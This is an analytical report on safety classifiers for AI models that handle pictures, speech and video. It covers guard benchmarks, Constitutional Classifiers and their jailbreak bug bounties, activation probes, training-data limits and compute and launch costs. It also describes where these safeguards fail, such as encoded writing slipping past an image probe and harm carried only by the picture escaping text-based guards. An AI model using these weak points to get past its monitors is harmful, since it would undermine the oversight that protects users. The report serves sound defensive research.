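A guard with an F1 of 0.914 is still far from usable as a filter. If precision and recall were both 0.914 and half of the test pictures were harmful, it would have wrongly flagged 8.6% of the harmless ones. Anthropic sets the thresholds of its text classifiers so that they flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. SingGuard's developers could raise its threshold to flag fewer harmless pictures, but F1 doesn't show how much recall would fall.

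Tests that pair a picture with a question show which part of the request a guard responds to. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) compares several guards on sets of harmful requests. On two sets in which the typed question was itself harmful, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 76.0% and 68.4% of requests. On VLSBench, where the question doesn't reveal the harm, it caught about 4%. LlavaGuard, which was built to judge pictures, showed the opposite pattern, catching 23.7% and 12.1% on the first two sets and 42.1% on VLSBench. Neither guard seems to have combined the two parts of the request well. A developer who tested Llama Guard 3 Vision only on requests with harmful wording would have concluded that it handled images fairly well.

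*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) addresses another source of harm, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Its guard judges the picture, question, reasoning and answer together. Its average F1 was 93.1% on four test sets built for the purpose, against 73.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. On a test with no pictures it scored 88.1%, slightly below a text-only specialist at 90.2%, so it can handle pictures with little loss of performance on text.

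Recent guards often write out some reasoning before the verdict. GuardReasoner-VL learned to do this from 123,000 examples with 631,000 steps of reasoning, and GuardReasoner-Omni extends the idea to video and audio. *ProGuard* (2025) trained its guard by reinforcement learning on 87,000 examples, balanced across text, pictures and combinations of the two to counter modality bias, in which a guard relies on the medium that dominated its training. ProGuard also had to describe kinds of harm missing from its list of categories, which is useful when people find new ways to misuse a model.

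### Models that apply a written policy

If a developer that uses a guard model changes its rules on pictures of knives, it has to relabel examples and retrain the model. A safety reasoning model receives the policy along with the content, so the developer can edit the policy instead.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models of this kind, which anyone can run with their own policy. OpenAI says the approach works especially well when harms are changing quickly, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or a developer has too few examples to train one. Examples are normally scarce outside text, so this design ought to suit pictures and recordings.

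The two open models accept only text, however, so an outside developer who wants to apply them to pictures has to caption the pictures first, which loses information. OpenAI's own products use a version that accepts pictures, and in the test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the check on finished images caught 87.3% of violations in standard mode. SingGuard is an attempt to give other developers a guard that accepts pictures and adapts to a supplied policy.

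A reasoning model can apply a rule only to hazards it recognises. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without extra data on biology or cybersecurity, so on those subjects it has only the knowledge its parent models had. The policy's wording can also fail on images. A rule against "step-by-step instructions" is clear for text but doesn't specify whether four drawings joined by arrows count. OpenAI avoided that problem in biology by writing a separate policy for images. OpenAI recommends these models where label quality matters more than delay, which rules them out for checking the first second of a spoken answer.

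### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models for text. Training examples are scarce, so Anthropic generates them. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, the process starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many example prompts and answers, both allowed and disallowed. The team then translates some of these and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. A fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor helps the classifiers learn what not to flag. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

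On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a bug bounty on an early prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week. Of the 339 people who tried it, four got through all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

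Constitutional Classifiers++, the system of Cunningham and colleagues, adds the exchange classifier and the staged checks described earlier. It also adds a linear probe, which turns the main model's activations into a score for each token *t*:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *h*<sub>t</sub> + *b*

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations from every layer of the model, and training changes only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A higher score means the probe is more confident of harm.

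Training a probe like this is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two answers might open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, then one gives a dangerous recipe and the other stays harmless. If training pushed every token towards its exchange's label, the probe would learn to score that shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful.

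Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the scores over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger a flag. They also weight each token's contribution to the training loss in proportion to exp(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>), where *z̄*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score, so the tokens with the highest scores dominate the loss. In a harmful exchange, the probe has to detect harm in at least some tokens, but not in all of them. In a harmless one, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight and greatly increases the loss.

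On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, close to the rate for a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier, and the final score is a nearly equal mix of the two.

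| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the evidence that it is the most robust is weak. If it were as vulnerable as the original design in the top row, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least as favourable as one vulnerability against 13, given the number of queries each received. The evidence that it is more robust than the two-stage system, with one vulnerability against five, is even weaker. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed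 substantial effort and automated tools.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of that traffic. The drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

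All of these results are for text exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't show how the system would treat a photograph or a recording.

Classifiers trained on written answers should still give some protection when a user sends a picture and the model replies in writing, because they can recognise a dangerous recipe however the user asked for it. But some answers make sense only alongside the picture. If the model writes "add the one on the left, then the blue one", the exchange classifier needs the picture too, for the same reason that Anthropic gave it the prompt. This protection is lost when the answer is itself a picture or a voice.

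### Probes for pictures and speech

Verma and colleagues built probes for media other than text. They looked for a layer of the main model where a picture and its caption, or a recording and its transcript, produce similar activations. Their measure, the U-Score, is

*U* = (average similarity of matching pairs) − (average similarity of mismatched pairs)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two sets of activations. If a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.3 to other captions on average, its contribution is 0.5. Subtracting the mismatched pairs matters because a layer in which everything looks alike would otherwise score well. The best layer was the 22nd of 28 in Molmo-7B, which accepts images, and the 21st of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B, which accepts speech. The team then trained a small network on the activations from that layer.

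The image probe caught an average of 95.4% of harmful requests across six sets of pictures with questions, including 92.2% of VLSBench. It averaged 79.8% on five sets of pictures containing disguised writing, because it caught nearly everything in four of them but only 0.4% in the fifth, where the writing was in an encoding that the main model may not have understood. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may miss harm in an input the main model doesn't understand, though the model is then less likely to give a useful answer.

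These figures measure only recall. As the paper describes the eleven sets, every item is an attack, so a probe that flagged every picture would score 100%. This is a real worry because the training data contained 3,024 harmful pairs and only 517 harmless ones, and all the harmless pairs came from MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding. A probe could do well on such data by learning to recognize MM-Vet questions and treating anything else as harmful.

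The speech probe's results hint at how often it raises false alarms. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% on five sets of requests that appear to be entirely harmful, but was 82.0% on Toxicity Jigsaw, a set of online comments. A rival classifier that flagged almost nothing scored about 50% on translated versions of those comments, so about half of them are probably harmless. If the speech probe missed harmful comments as often as it missed harmful requests, it would have wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones.

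Verma and colleagues' equivalent probe for typed English scored 93.2% on the same comments. On the five harmful sets, the speech probe did slightly better on average than the text probe, so it may simply flag more of everything. The two probes also used different main models, which could explain part of the gap.

### Whether a probe trained on text works on other media

Verma and colleagues trained a separate probe for each medium, so their results don't show whether a probe trained on text works on other media. Testing this directly would mean training a probe on typed requests, fixing its weights and threshold, and then running it on pictures and recordings of both harmful and harmless requests.

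Applying a text probe to a new language is partly like applying it to images, audio or video. Verma and colleagues trained a probe on 37 of 73 languages and invented codes. It was 81.9% accurate on those left out of its training, compared with 84.9% across all 73. A probe can therefore work on a form of input absent from its training, provided the main model represents the new form much like the old one.

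For clean speech, that condition probably holds. Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction learned from typed prompts worked about as well on speech as one learned from speech, and a probe is also a direction in activation space. But they measured how removing the direction changed the model's refusals, not how many harmful recordings a threshold set on text would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

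Pictures look harder, because of the component that D'Incà and colleagues found in the activations of all pictures, whatever they showed. If every picture adds the same vector *c* to the activations, a linear probe's score becomes

*w* · (*h* + *c*) + *b* = *z* + *w* · *c*

Because every score moves by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful pictures above harmless ones as well as before, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose the scores of harmless text follow a normal distribution and the developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of it. If pictures raise every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 1.8% of harmless pictures. If they lower every score by that much, the probe flags almost no harmless pictures but misses more harmful ones.

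A uniform shift is easy to correct, since the developer needs only harmless pictures to set a new threshold. But this won't help if the danger in a picture doesn't change the activations along the direction the probe measures. Xiao and colleagues found this problem with refusals, where Qwen3-VL-8B often detected the danger and answered anyway. A probe trained to predict refusal would probably miss those cases. One trained on harm labels might catch them, because if the model can describe the danger, its activations must contain some information about it.

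Thresholds are fragile even when the medium stays the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on models later derived from it. They did in the sense that they ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in the later models. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so the old direction still points mostly the right way.

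But a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful, which is close to the rough estimate for Verma and colleagues' speech probe. If text probes make this many mistakes on new text, a developer should expect at least as many on new media until someone measures them.

This evidence supports starting from a text probe when extending a safeguard to clean speech, as long as the developer resets the threshold on real recordings. The case for training directly on the new kind of input is much stronger for images than for clean speech.

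### What developers can train on

Text guards have far more training data than guards that read images. PolyGuard, a multilingual text guard that Verma and colleagues used for comparison, had 1.91 million training examples. ProGuard had 87,000 text and image examples combined, and Verma and colleagues' image probe had 3,541.

Generating more examples is harder for images than for text. Claude can write thousands of fake requests and answers about weapons, and Anthropic can keep them inside the company. To do the same for images, a developer would have to get a generator to draw accurate diagrams of dangerous procedures, which its safeguards exist to prevent, and then have experts check them. Turning written requests into pictures of text is much easier, but a guard trained that way is trained on many screenshots and very few photographs of things like laboratory glassware. OpenAI's set of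 772 images for testing its biology monitor suggests how small such collections can be, even at a company with its own image generator.

A speech synthesiser can convert any written example into a recording, and both Kang and colleagues and Verma and colleagues got their training data this way. However, Verma and colleagues used the same synthesiser, Kokoro, to make the training recordings and most of the test recordings. Their speech probe was never tested on voices much different from those in its training data, and its accuracy on people talking over a television could be much lower.

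Images of child sexual abuse are the extreme case, because a developer can't simply collect and label a dataset. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, and each use harms the children in them again, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to the company's announcement, republished by Newsroom America as *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The classifier also gives a separate signal for whether a picture may be AI-generated.

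OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This would nearly halve the work of the people who review flagged images. The estimate doesn't establish recall, because nobody counted the abusive images that both tools missed.

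Reviewers at fal, an early user that hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. SafetyKit, a content-review company that was also an early user, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The 72% is precision on high-confidence flags only, and the 90% is recall reported without a false-alarm rate, so the two can't be combined into an overall score.

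Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* explains that reviewers use the classifier's risk scores to decide what to look at first. Google's Content Safety API also ranks images and videos for review, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. Human review makes sense with a precision of 72%, since automatic bans would be wrong for more than a quarter of even the most confident flags.

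## What multimodal safeguards cost in data, computing and launch time

A developer needs a written policy, expert reviewers, labelled examples and red teaming to build a classifier. Once built, the classifier uses computing power and adds delay every time it checks a request, and it blocks some users by mistake.

As a product grows, the cost of running checks rises with the number of requests, but the cost of a policy and a test set does not. If the policy and test set cost $1 million (an invented figure), that comes to a tenth of a cent per request over a billion requests. A check that costs a tenth of a cent to run would also cost $1 million for those requests, and another $1 million for every further billion.

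### Policies, test sets and testers

A policy for a new medium takes more work if the developer wants to allow as much as it safely can. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour describes the launch rules for GPT-4o's image generator as a move from blanket refusals to a more precise approach. A ban on pictures of public figures is short and easy to test, but a rule that allows satire and forbids harassment needs examples of both, and people who can agree on how to classify them.

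The size of a test set depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Measuring a recall of about 95% to within two percentage points takes about 456 harmful items. Measuring it separately for ten categories of harm takes about 4,600, and scoring languages or media separately multiplies that number again. Measuring a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points takes about 15,000 harmless items, but those are much easier to find than harmful diagrams and recordings.

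Training a safeguard takes more data than testing one. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI says it builds its ordinary moderation classifiers from thousands of hand-curated safe and unsafe examples. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its open safety reasoning models.

Red teaming takes many hours of skilled work. The bug bounty on the first Constitutional Classifiers, which offered up to $15,000, took more than 3,000 hours over two months, by Anthropic's estimate. A later public demonstration took about 3,700 more, and Anthropic paid its four winners $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour, which is low because nearly everyone worked unpaid. Cunningham and colleagues report another 1,736 hours on their final system. In total, testing text safeguards on one group of subjects took over 8,400 hours, or four to five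 years of full-time work for one person.

Some of this work has to be repeated for each medium. In Anthropic's public demonstration, Claude graded the answers automatically by comparing each one with an answer from a model without safeguards. Even with text, the grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. A grader for images would also have to determine whether a diagram contains the same steps as a written recipe, and someone would have to test whether it can do this.

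### The overhead formula

Computing is the easiest running cost to estimate. Let *c* be the cost of a check as a fraction of what the main model spends on the same request, and *s* the share of traffic that the check sees. The computing overhead is the sum over all the checks:

overhead = *s*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose that one heavy classifier costs a quarter as much as the main model and checks everything. The overhead is 1 × 25%, or 25%. Now put a cheap check in front of it, which costs 1% as much as the main model and passes 5% of traffic on:

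(1 × 1%) + (0.05 × 25%) = 2.25%

The developer has cut the overhead by a factor of eleven without changing the heavy classifier. But the light first check must use very little compute, because it runs on all the traffic. If it used 5% as much compute as the main model, the total overhead would rise to 6.25%, and the first check would account for four fifths of it. It also has to catch nearly everything harmful, because anything it misses never reaches the heavy classifier.

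Delay adds up in the same way, but the average is less useful. If the light check takes 20 milliseconds and the heavy one 600, the average delay is 50 milliseconds, while the one request in twenty that gets both checks is delayed by 620 milliseconds. A reader of a written answer might not notice, but on a voice call that delay would nearly triple GPT-4o's average response time.

A developer can avoid delaying an answer by running the computationally heavy safety check while the model responds. OpenAI does this in some circumstances with Safety Reasoner, its internal safety reasoning model. OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds a problem, but the user may already have read or heard part of the answer.

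### What developers have measured

Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% in computing overhead. Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt that design and compared it with three newer ones. The last column of the table is a rough calculation, which assumes the rebuilt version also added 23.7% to the main model's computing.

| System | Cost relative to the rebuilt first design | Approximate overhead on the main model |
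|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the first design because it used a larger model to check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system needs 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Compared with the first design, it needs about 29 times less.

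Cascading accounts for only part of the saving. According to the same paper, replacing the exchange classifier with a newer model cut its compute use about threefold. At that rate, the new classifier would use about 50 on the table's scale if it ran on everything and 2.75 if it ran on 5.5% of traffic, compared with a measured 3.5. The formula also underestimates the two-stage system by almost the same proportion, giving 21.7 against a measured 27.8. The simplest explanation is that the new classifier saved somewhat less than threefold. Another is that flagged exchanges are longer than average, in which case a developer should count the share of tokens passed on, not the share of conversations.

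The probe itself needs almost no computing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The system that uses an eighth of the computing would have refused about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage system. For a developer, the saving is probably worth the extra refusals, since the people affected can usually rephrase.

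Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is close to the 0.8% in the table. The same separate classifier would be a larger share of the total cost with a cheaper main model.

These figures are all for text, but OpenAI's only comparable figure may be for images or video. In October 2025, the company said that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. That is close to the 19% share for Anthropic's first system (a 23.7% overhead). OpenAI did not name the launches, but it uses Safety Reasoner to check images and Sora 2 videos as they are generated, so the 16% could come from one of those products. The figure excludes the smaller classifiers that select what the reasoning model examines.

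### How pictures, speech and video change the bill

A guard that reads the whole request has much more to process when the request includes a video. The table shows the effect on overhead, and all its numbers are invented. A typed question is 70 tokens, a picture 1,000, a minute of speech 600, and a minute of video 15,600 (one 250-token frame per second, plus the sound). The main model always writes a 300-token answer, and each token it writes costs five times as much as one it reads. The guard reads the question, the attachment and the answer at a tenth of the main model's reading price.

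| Request | Tokens the main model reads | Tokens the guard reads | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 70 | 370 | 2.4% |
| A minute of speech | 600 | 900 | 4.3% |
| Typed question and a picture | 1,070 | 1,370 | 5.3% |
| Typed question and a minute of video | 15,670 | 15,970 | 9.3% |

The guard reads 43 times as many tokens for the video as for the typed question, but the overhead rises only about fourfold because the main model has to read the video too. The main model uses most of its computing on writing when it answers a typed question, and on reading when it is given a long video. The guard only reads, so its overhead is higher for the video. In this example the overhead can never exceed 10%, but a developer that runs separate checks on the frames, the sound and the combination would incur it several times over.

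Actual token counts vary with image resolution and the number of video frames a system samples, so developers can reduce the computing the guard needs by giving it less detail. This is risky if the main model receives more detail than the guard does.

In a long conversation, a joint check also has to re-read earlier pictures, but caching, which stores the results of the first reading for reuse, avoids most of the repeated computation. OpenAI charges $32 per million new audio input tokens for its voice model GPT-Realtime-2 and $0.40 per million cached ones, an 80-fold difference. If a guard got the same discount, re-reading a 1,000-token picture in each of nine later turns would cost about as much as 113 new tokens, instead of 9,000.

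Probes suit video particularly well because they add negligible computation no matter how long the clip is. But there is much less evidence that they work on images than on text, and any clip a probe flags still needs a second check that processes all of it.

### What it costs to check a minute of speech

Published prices give a more realistic estimate for speech. OpenAI's streaming transcription model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, costs $0.017 per minute of audio. OpenRouter lists *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller of OpenAI's open safety reasoning models, at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

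A minute of speech is about 150 words, or 200 tokens. If the written policy adds 1,000 tokens and the reasoning model writes 300 before its verdict, checking the transcript costs about $0.00018, roughly a hundredth of the cost of transcribing the speech. A developer would therefore save the most money on a transcript filter by using cheaper speech recognition, and can afford a much better text classifier.

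Suppose that a voice model takes in ten tokens per second of speech and produces twenty. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-Realtime-2, a minute split evenly between the user and the model costs $0.048, of which $0.0096 is for audio input and $0.0384 is for audio output. Transcribing the minute and checking the text adds 36% to that cost, a larger overhead than that of Anthropic's first classifiers. Nearly all of the added cost is for transcription.

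The estimate is probably too high for OpenAI, because retail prices include a profit and a company's own checks may use a cheaper speech recogniser or transcribe in batches. The main model also has to re-read earlier parts of a call, which raises its cost and lowers the guard's share of the total. But a small company that builds a voice product pays retail prices.

### How long launches took

Building safeguards also takes time. OpenAI has several times shown a capability publicly well before releasing it, and those delays give a rough idea of how long.

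| Capability | Shown | Released | Time between | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input, GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | From 25 September 2023, to paying users | 195 days | Speed; one news report also mentioned safety tests |
| Voice, GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 30 July 2024, to a small group of subscribers | 78 days | Refusals, user experience and infrastructure |
| Image output, GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 316 days | Infrastructure, usability and safety |
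| Camera and screen sharing | May 2024 | After the July 2024 voice release | More than 78 days | None specific to these features |

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 (Willison, 2023), it called image input a research preview. Reports gave different reasons. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was still working to speed the feature up, according to *Everything you need to know about GPT-4*, while Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI was conducting more safety tests. Both reasons may have applied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) describes safety work from the months that followed, including red teaming on extremism and scientific proficiency, trials with a diverse group of early testers, and limits on what the model would say about people. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people also tried image descriptions through Be My Eyes between March and early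 August, before that trial grew to thousands.

GPT-4o's voice is the only case in which OpenAI publicly moved a launch date and named safety as a reason. OpenAI showed the voice in May 2024 and planned to give it to a small group of subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed another month. In its statement, reproduced in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024), OpenAI said that it was, for example, "improving the model’s ability to detect and refuse certain content". It also cited work on the user experience and on preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time.

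Safety accounts for an unknown part of the delay of about a month to ChatGPT's Advanced Voice, and the rest of the 78 days was already planned. OpenAI had withdrawn its Sky voice in May because it sounded too much like the actress Scarlett Johansson, but it did not connect this with the postponement. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today* reports that the model launched with four preset voices. Axios (2024) reported that OpenAI hoped to offer the feature to all subscribers by the autumn.

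Image output took the longest to release, four times as long as voice, and it is the delay that OpenAI's stated reasons explain least. In *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company said it would spend the "weeks and months" ahead working on the infrastructure, usability and safety needed to release the remaining kinds of input and output. It did not say how much of that time each would need, or why image output would take longer than voice. Testers were using versions of GPT-4o that could produce images by June 2024, so red teaming of image output began at least nine months before its release.

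In June 2024, OpenAI said only that it was working on video and screen sharing separately and would keep people posted. Video may have launched later because it reached testers last, as features tested last tend to launch last. Testers began with audio and text, then got image input in the second phase, image output in the third and live video in the fourth. Two years later, GPT-Live also launched without a camera.

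### Why the public gap is a poor measure of preparation

The time between a demonstration and a release depends partly on when a company chooses to hold the demonstration. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4V's image input 195 days before its general release, but had finished training the model in 2022, at least 268 days before the release, according to the *GPT-4V System Card*. Outside testing of GPT-4o began in early March 2024, ten weeks before the public demonstration and nearly five months before the first subscribers could use its voice feature.

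OpenAI introduced GPT-Live and began releasing it on the same day, 8 July 2026. The company had built new spoken tests and safeguards that act while the model is talking, but how long these took is not publicly known.

The GPT-4o testing shows how the work grows over a project. The first phase had 10 testers, who held single-turn conversations. The second had 30, and the third and fourth each had 65, who held longer conversations. OpenAI counted more than 70 outside experts when it demonstrated the model in May, and more than 100 by August. Much of the testing therefore happened after the demonstration, when people were already asking for the product.

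### Work that can start before the model exists

Before a developer has a model that handles a medium, it can write a policy for that medium, recruit experts, settle the legal questions about sensitive data, and collect harmful and harmless examples. It can also train classifiers that examine the content itself, such as one that checks finished pictures, on the output of an earlier generator or a competitor's. For GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI converted its existing written tests into speech, which requires only a speech synthesiser.

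Refusal training, red teaming, probes and any reliable measurement of a filter's recall all require the model itself. For example, a test on pictures from an older generator would not have shown that recall fell in the thinking mode of Images 2.0.

Some measurements also need real users. Cunningham and colleagues measured how often their final system would refuse ordinary requests by running it for a month on live traffic without letting it block anything, a method called shadow deployment. A new medium has no traffic before launch, so there is good reason to release to a small group first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's voice, and to ask users of an old product to share recordings for testing its successor, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live.

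Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy takes 4 weeks, a test set 10, and red teaming with retraining 14. A company that starts only when it has a model needs 28 weeks, while one that has already finished the policy and test set needs 14. Preparing early risks little wasted work if the company is sure it will eventually release a model for that medium. For biology this seems an easy decision, since a policy on dangerous diagrams will be useful whichever image model comes next. Harms that nobody has anticipated are harder to prepare for, because red teamers can find them only once they have a model to attack.

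### The case that the next launch will be quicker

OpenAI's experience gives some reason to expect safeguards for later launches to take less time. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-4o's image generator benefited from the company's existing safety infrastructure and from lessons from DALL·E and Sora. The next major versions of its image generator followed after 13 months, 5 months and 2 months.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* and *ChatGPT Images 2.5* pages, published five months apart, describe similar layers of safeguards. The main difference is that language models have replaced the specialised classifiers at the first step. The safeguards evidently did not prevent a release every few months. A shorter interval between releases doesn't prove that the safety work got faster, though, because the company may have made smaller improvements to the generator.

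Safety reasoning models also make reuse easier, because OpenAI can update their policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches with strict rules and a lot of computing, then adjusts the rules as it learns what people do. This approach replaces one-time data labelling and weeks of training with computing on every request.

Which option is cheaper depends on volume. If a dedicated classifier costs $300,000 to build and almost nothing to run, and each check by a reasoning model costs $0.00018, as in the speech example, the classifier pays for itself after about 1.7 billion checks. OpenAI, whose users create 4 billion images a week, would reach that number in about three days at one check per image. A company that makes 100,000 checks a day would take about 45 years.

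Large developers therefore have an incentive to use a reasoning model at launch and replace it with a trained classifier where the rules have settled. A small developer might never need the classifier, except for images and speech, which OpenAI's open reasoning models can't accept as input.

Reasoning models also make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested each model on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert labels for every policy. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% right and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3%. This scoring is strict, and the models may do much better on a single policy. All the test items were text.

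Reusing safeguards mostly saves work similar to that done for an earlier launch. OpenAI needed new controls for motion when Images 2.6 added it, and it needed safeguards that could interrupt GPT-Live once the model began to listen and speak at once. Experience with written answers would not have supplied those safeguards. Sharing one reasoning model across products saves time on separate classifiers but makes the safeguards less independent, because a hazard the model fails to recognise may get through in every product that relies on it.
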